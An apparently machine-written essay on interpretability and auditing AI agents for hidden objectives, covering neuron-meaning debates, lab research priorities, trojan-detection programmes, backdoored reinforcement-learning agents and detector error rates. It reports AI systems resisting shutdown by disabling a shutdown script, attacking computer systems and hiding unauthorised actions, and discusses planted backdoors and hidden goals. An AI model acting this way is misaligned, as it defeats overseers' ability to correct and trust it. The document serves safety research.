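| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with two related jobs | About 7 |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles not yet understood | 2–4 |

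It would be easy to read this as a rise from 1.7% to 90% as models grew. Mowshowitz warns against that comparison, and the table shows why. Most of the rise happened within GPT-2 XL, whose neurons were the same in 2026 as in 2023. Better tools, or a looser standard for what counts as one meaning, must explain it. The InceptionV1 neuron hadn't changed either. At most, the difference between 70% and 90% could reflect something about larger models, and even that compares neurons in one model with poles in another. (A pole appears to be one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron's activity can go. A neuron that did one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative would then count as two clean poles.)

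The evidence therefore suggests more strongly that researchers misread their early models than that the models were misleading because they were small. This matters for recurrent networks because, if the problem was hasty interpretation, studying larger models would not prevent it.

Other recent work shows how much depends on the definition. *NeuronScope* (2026) introduces a method for breaking a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings, and a basic version of it found about five clusters of meaning per neuron at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Cammarata might describe such a neuron as having one job with four offshoots. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) support part of his case in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*. A neuron that seems to mix the concepts "lender" and "riverside" may just be responding to the word "bank". They argue that standard measures wrongly count some of this overlap as superposition.

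IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. An anonymous OpenAI employee thought it might be remembered as a major moment in the history of science. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion paper, which should make the figures easier to judge.

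Nanda's other criticism is more important for audits. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, combinations of neurons may not. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Cammarata accepts that a concept like deception is made of smaller parts, but is more hopeful. He expects each neuron researchers understand to make its neighbours easier to understand, so mapping the whole network may be easier than searching for deception directly. His strongest hope, which he calls highly speculative, is that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

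### What research groups now work on

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already shifted its main aim from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving problems it thinks matter for the safe development of advanced AI, according to a December 2025 post by Nanda and colleagues. The team measures progress with *proxy tasks*, which are tasks on today's models that give clear feedback and stand in for the real goal. One example is finding an objective that someone has hidden in a model, and predicting the effect of an intervention can be another.

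Their work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024, persuaded them. They had judged each autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilt a model's activations, but in hindsight they couldn't tell what a given improvement in accuracy was worth. They learned more from trying to use the autoencoders. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

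They also recommend trying simple methods first. In one of their experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the script that would shut it down, which looks like a desire to survive. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. They needed no access to its internals. (Some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted in later tests by another group.)

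The team leaves toy models, very small language models and even specially constructed model organisms off its list of settings that are useful from many points of view, because researchers can too easily spend time on quirks that don't generalise. It also says that research on models far from future systems mostly shows which methods work, since few of the particular findings will be directly useful. Both points are about language models, but they seem to apply at least as strongly to recurrent networks trained on laboratory tasks.

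Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Its interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey says in his December 2026 update that the team now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and the text alone may not show this. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

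These decisions are evidence of what well-informed researchers expect to be useful soon, but weaker evidence of what would be useful with more time. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and they want some of the field to continue with it, but they think too many researchers already prefer it. A commenter on their post objected that the greatest scientific advances rarely began with a plan for how they would be used, and asked readers to imagine Newton having to supply one.

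Others think interpretability researchers are too quick to announce a crisis. *Methodological disaster zone* observes that post-training researchers have also had setbacks, but kept working and made progress. Goodfire still pursues a distant aim it calls "intentional design", though it says it isn't attached to any particular technique for achieving it.

Even the DeepMind team doesn't rule out work on small models, but it holds such projects to a higher standard. They need a convincing account of the larger problem they address and a task that would show progress on it. Most studies of small recurrent networks weren't designed to meet that standard, because they were done to learn about brains.

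## What result from small networks would count as evidence about large agents?

For audits of goals, the task that Google DeepMind's team asks for could be a validation test, in which researchers apply a method to networks they already understand and check its results. Neuroscientists have a good test of this kind for dynamics. No complete equivalent seems to exist for objectives, although several studies include parts of one.

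### Recovering dynamics that the testers already know

Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, set out to test methods that infer a brain's dynamics from recordings. Researchers had often tried such methods on simulated chaotic systems, which are well understood but don't perform any task. The benchmark uses trained networks instead:

1. Train a network on a task and keep the network as the answer key.
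2. Run it, and turn the activity of a sample of its units into random spikes like those of neurons.
3. Give the method the spikes of some of these simulated neurons and have it predict the activity of all of them.
4. Compare the dynamics that the method inferred with those of the original network.

The easiest of the three datasets comes from a network that performs the three-bit memory task, and the next easiest from one trained on the same family of fifteen tasks as Driscoll's networks. In the hardest, RandomTarget, a network controls six muscles that move a simulated arm to a target, and it has to correct for bumps along the way. Its outputs affect its next inputs, as an agent's do. But the position of the target is one of those inputs, so even here nobody has to discover the network's goal.

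Versteeg and colleagues mainly found that a method can reproduce a network's activity almost perfectly and still misidentify its mechanism. They fitted 30 models with 3 to 64 dimensions to the three-bit memory data. The smallest models were too simple to fit it well, and the largest tended to contain extra activity that had no counterpart in the original network. Earlier work had found that this extra activity can even improve the fit, so the best-fitting model may have the wrong mechanism.

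The method can also fail when it must infer the network's inputs as well, as it usually must with a brain. Some models reproduced the activity almost exactly but got the inputs badly wrong. Only the models with accurate inputs recovered the expected fixed points.

The one-unit memory shows how this can happen. Suppose the unit is resting at +0.96. Here are two accounts of what keeps it there:

dh/dt = −h + tanh(2h)

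dh/dt = −h + 0.96

In the first equation, the unit's own recurrent weight holds the value. In the second, the unit has no memory, and a constant outside input holds the value. Both equations predict exactly the same activity. A small push would not distinguish them either, since the unit would return to +0.96 in both cases. Pushing the unit to −0.5 would distinguish them, because it would then go to −0.96 under the first equation and back to +0.96 under the second.

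An auditor has a similar problem with an agent that keeps working towards some outcome. The agent may have learned that objective, or something in its prompt may keep supplying it, and its behaviour could look the same either way.

Versteeg and colleagues offer measures of fit and of invented activity that don't require the right answer, and in the 30 models these agreed closely with the measures that do. They have no such measure for the accuracy of inferred inputs, so researchers can reliably catch errors in those only on networks where they know the true inputs. That is a good reason to test a method on such networks first, as Jamkhandi and colleagues did when they followed the benchmark's procedure on MemoryPro before applying JEDI to recordings from monkeys' motor cortex.

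### What a test about objectives needs

An auditor with a model's weights doesn't need to infer its dynamics from spikes, but could borrow the design of the benchmark. The answer key would have to contain each network's objective, and the test would have to meet five conditions:

- The objective varies independently of the rule input.
- The networks behave alike in training conditions but pursue different outcomes elsewhere.
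- The auditors don't know which network has which objective.
- Some of the networks have no planted objective.
- The researchers predict how the method will do on a larger model before they try it there.

In an invented experiment based on the corridor with the light at the right-hand end, the agent also carries a parcel, and a rule input specifies whether it picks up the red one or the blue one. The designer wants the agent to take every parcel to the light. Some agents have learned to do this, while others have learned to take parcels to the right-hand end, wherever the light is.

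If all the light-seeking agents ran under the red rule and all the others under the blue rule, a probe that detected only the rule would appear to identify the objective every time. The same probe would be right only half the time if the two groups were equal in size and every agent ran under both rules.

Producing the agents is harder because two rewards that agree on every training trial produce exactly the same network from the same start. The experimenter therefore has to introduce a difference. One way is to move the light in a small share of training trials and reward the two groups differently on those trials. The auditors must not see these trials, or they could find the answer by watching.

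Another way is to have the training method produce the difference. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the highest average reward with training to minimise the worst *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible reward in a given environment. If the light is on the right in 99% of trials and on the left in 1%, an agent that always goes right earns an average of 0.99 out of 1, but its regret when the light is on the left is 1, the largest possible. The paper proves that an agent can learn the wrong goal while approximately maximising average reward, but not while approximately minimising the worst regret. In its grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust to this problem, though they did not always find the ideal policy.

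These two methods could produce agents with different objectives without anyone planting them. But a detector might then pick up traces of the training method instead of the objective. The agents without a planted objective are controls for this problem, so their training should match the other agents' training as closely as possible, including the share of unusual trials.

The strength of the evidence also depends on what the auditors have to report. An auditor who only has to say "normal" or "abnormal" could succeed by noticing anything odd. If the planted objective could be any of several, such as the right-hand end, the nearest wall or the square where the parcel started, the auditor has to predict which one the agent will pursue when the light moves.

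When researchers make the prediction, they should fix the method's settings and state what result would count as failure. They can predict a ranking instead of a percentage. If they rank five methods on small networks and predict the same ranking on a language model, they have a 1 in 120 chance of being exactly right by luck. The ranking could stay the same even if every method does worse on the larger model.

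### Planted behaviour in small agents

The largest collection of suitable agents comes from computer security. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme to find *trojans*, which are behaviours planted in a model that appear only when its input contains a particular trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes 19,264 models built for the programme, about half of them with trojans. The datasets include 1,912 agents trained by reinforcement learning, some with only a few small layers.

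In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) trained agents of this kind in LavaWorld, where an agent must cross a small grid to a green square through a gap in a line of lava. They trained each trojaned agent in ten copies of the game at once, eight of which were normal. In the other two, a trigger altered the numbers the agent received, for example by adding the same amount to each, and the agent earned its reward for entering the lava instead of reaching the green square.

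Without the trigger, the trojaned agents reached the green square 98% to 99% of the time, about as often as the ordinary agents (98%), which serve as controls. With the trigger, the trojaned agents went into the lava 98% of the time.

The programme also hid the answers from its auditors. Teams submitted detection programs, and the US standards institute, NIST, ran them without a network connection on models the teams had never seen. However, the teams knew roughly what to expect. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* says that a known percentage of the agents in the public LavaWorld training set carry a known trigger. Someone auditing a real model knows neither the percentage nor the trigger.

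TrojAI doesn't meet the condition about rule inputs, because the trigger is an input that selects a behaviour, much as a rule input does. A detector that finds a trojan has found a secret rule, which is useful for security but doesn't show that the detector could find an objective that the agent has on every trial. The programme also doesn't supply the kind of prediction described above. Reese and colleagues found that a technique that worked in one domain, such as images, often failed in another, such as language, and that teams needed to do a lot of new work each time.

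*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* comes closer on the objectives themselves. Its agents learn to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, and many then learn to find a different one. The researchers gave each agent 276 choices between pairs of objects, with 100 trials for each pair, and tested whether one score per object could explain the choices:

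P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A)))

If object A scores 1 point above object B, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time. If B also scores 1 point above object C, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences are therefore fairly consistent, which makes it more reasonable to treat them as objectives than if each choice were an isolated habit.

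Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. For example, one agent might first learn to seek diamonds and another to seek rings, before both learn to seek crosses. Despite having the same second stage of training, they might choose differently in a maze without crosses. For each of the eight second-stage goals, the study has twelve agents with different first goals. An auditor could try to work out an agent's first goal from its weights, then check the answer against the agent's measured preferences.

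The study did not run such an audit, and its agents are not recurrent. In the main analysis, each training sequence produced only one agent, so an auditor could confuse the effect of a first goal with that of a random starting point.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study closer to an audit. The agent's policy is a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can read. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Reading the policy helped detect that the agent had learned the wrong goal, and a policy trained on randomly placed goals and lava then solved the varied versions. This is one example in a game designed to expose the problem, and the researchers knew what to look for. It also avoids the main difficulty, because a person can read a decision tree without any special method.

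Sokoban is the obvious place to try a complete test on recurrent networks. Taufeeque and colleagues know a lot about how their networks plan, but trained them all for the same outcome. Someone could train new networks on boards where every target is on a blue square, except for a few boards where the targets and blue squares are in different places. They would reward some networks for putting boxes on targets and others for putting them on blue squares. If the account of path channels is right, the paths that the network extends backwards should begin at targets in the first group and at blue squares in the second. An auditor who didn't know which group each network belonged to could then sort them by where these paths begin, before seeing them play on the boards that separate targets from blue squares.

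### Why the error rates don't carry over

Suppose that in such a test a method detects 90% of planted objectives and raises false alarms on 10% of clean networks. If half the networks have a planted objective, as in TrojAI, then 90% of its alarms are correct.

Auditors then apply it to 1,000 real models, of which 2% have an objective of this kind. It finds 18 of the 20 models that have one and raises false alarms on 98 of the 980 that don't. Only about 15.5% of the alarms are true. In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the share of models with the objective, then

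share of alarms that are true = d b / (d b + f (1 − b)) = 0.018 / 0.116

Even this assumes that d and f stay the same on large models. The table shows what happens if they change:

| Invented case | Models with the objective (%) | Detection (%) | False alarms (%) | Alarms per 1,000 models | True alarms (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test on small networks | 50 | 90 | 10 | 500 | 90 |
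| Real models, same rates | 2 | 90 | 10 | 116 | 15.5 |
| Real models, both rates worse | 2 | 60 | 20 | 208 | 5.8 |
| Real models, fewer false alarms | 2 | 90 | 1 | 28 | 65 |

A method with many false alarms can still be useful for deciding which models to investigate. If its error rates are the same as on small networks, only 2 of the 884 models it doesn't flag have the objective. But someone has to investigate the 116 it does flag, and for a large agent each investigation could take weeks.

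A method's rates of false alarms and missed objectives will probably both change between small networks and large agents. Suppose a method checks each unit separately and flags the network if any unit looks suspicious. If each clean unit has a 0.04% chance of looking suspicious by accident, independently of the others, the method will flag a clean network of 256 units about 10% of the time and one of 10,000 units about 98% of the time. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the method would then miss more real objectives.

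Reese and colleagues report that the effectiveness of methods for detecting trojans changed with model size. Methods that looked for statistical oddities in the weights worked best on small models. They were much less effective on large ones, where the traces of a trojan were no longer statistically significant. Methods that worked backwards to find the trigger did better as models grew, but needed more computation. For large language models, they consider the traditional methods obsolete, partly because there are too many possible triggers to search.

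False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Detectors often flagged a badly trained model's ordinary errors as a trojan, so the organisers tried to make all the models as accurate as possible. Some models had developed trojan-like weaknesses without anyone planting them, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. A "clean" model is therefore only one in which nobody has planted anything. If a method raises an alarm on a clean language model, the alarm may be false or may reflect a real problem that nobody knew about.

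Detection rates can differ between models of the same size. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two versions of a language model with about a billion parameters. Both showed the same planted behaviour about 71% of the time, but one had lost much of its general ability and repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The logit lens, one of AuditBench's internal tools, revealed words related to the planted behaviour more often in the undamaged version. Across 19 such models, the lens's success rose with the model's score on a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76). These results show that detection rates depend partly on how the test models were built. They don't prove that greater ability made the models easier to read, because the models also differed in several other ways.

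One clear advantage of small networks is that researchers can train enough of them to measure a low false-alarm rate. If a method raises no false alarms on 300 clean networks, its true rate on such networks is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce at least one false alarm 95% of the time. If it raises none on only ten, the true rate could still be as high as about 26%. AuditBench's 56 language models all have a planted behaviour, so success on them does not measure a method's false-alarm rate.

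Researchers could also measure how the rates change with network size. They might test networks with 64, 256 and 1,024 units, predict both rates for a network with 4,096, and then test that prediction. If it fails within one family of recurrent networks, researchers would have little reason to trust a similar prediction about a transformer with billions of weights. Even if it succeeds, extending it to a transformer would need its own test.

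### What success and failure each show

Small networks are mostly easy cases because they have few units, a short list of possible objectives, and no ability to hide anything. A method that can't find an objective in a small network will probably not find one in a large agent, but many methods that work on small networks might still fail on large agents.

If a test on small networks is easy to pass, failing it is stronger evidence about a method than passing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of proposed methods would work on large agents. Of these, 95% would pass the test, but so would 60% of the methods that don't work on large agents. A pass then raises the chance that a method works on large agents from 20% to 28%, while a failure lowers it to 3%.

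A harder test makes success more informative. If only 60% of useful methods and 10% of the others passed it, a pass would raise the chance that a method is useful from 20% to 60%, and a failure would lower it to 10%. Researchers should therefore make the small cases as difficult as they can while still knowing the answers.

One way to do this comes from Wang and colleagues, who wanted to make their test models more like ordinary ones. They mixed the weights of the model with the planted behaviour and those of the original model:

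W = (1 − q) W(original) + q W(planted)

The strength of the planted behaviour depends on q, from absent at q = 0 to full strength at q = 1. A researcher could lower q in steps and record the value of q at which each method stops working. This would give more information about a method than a single test at full strength, as long as the researcher checked at each step that the model still had the behaviour.

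As with the microprocessor, a failure counts against a method only if the test case meets the method's assumptions. The main exception is therefore a method that relies on abilities only large models have. Auditors can ask a language model to explain its decision, have it write a user's next message, or train a copy of it to describe its activations in English. A 256-unit network that reports angles can do none of these. If useful and useless methods of this kind would fail on it equally often, a failure does not change the 20% chance.

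Wang and colleagues studied small language models that another group had trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car, and to answer only "yes" or "no". When auditors asked one of these models for its reasons, it gave none, and the audit did worse than on a retrained version that could still explain itself. Someone who tried only the original model might have concluded that asking for reasons doesn't work, when the training had removed the model's ability to give them. A method like this should be tested on the smallest model that still has the ability it depends on. For most of the methods that did best on AuditBench, that means a language model.
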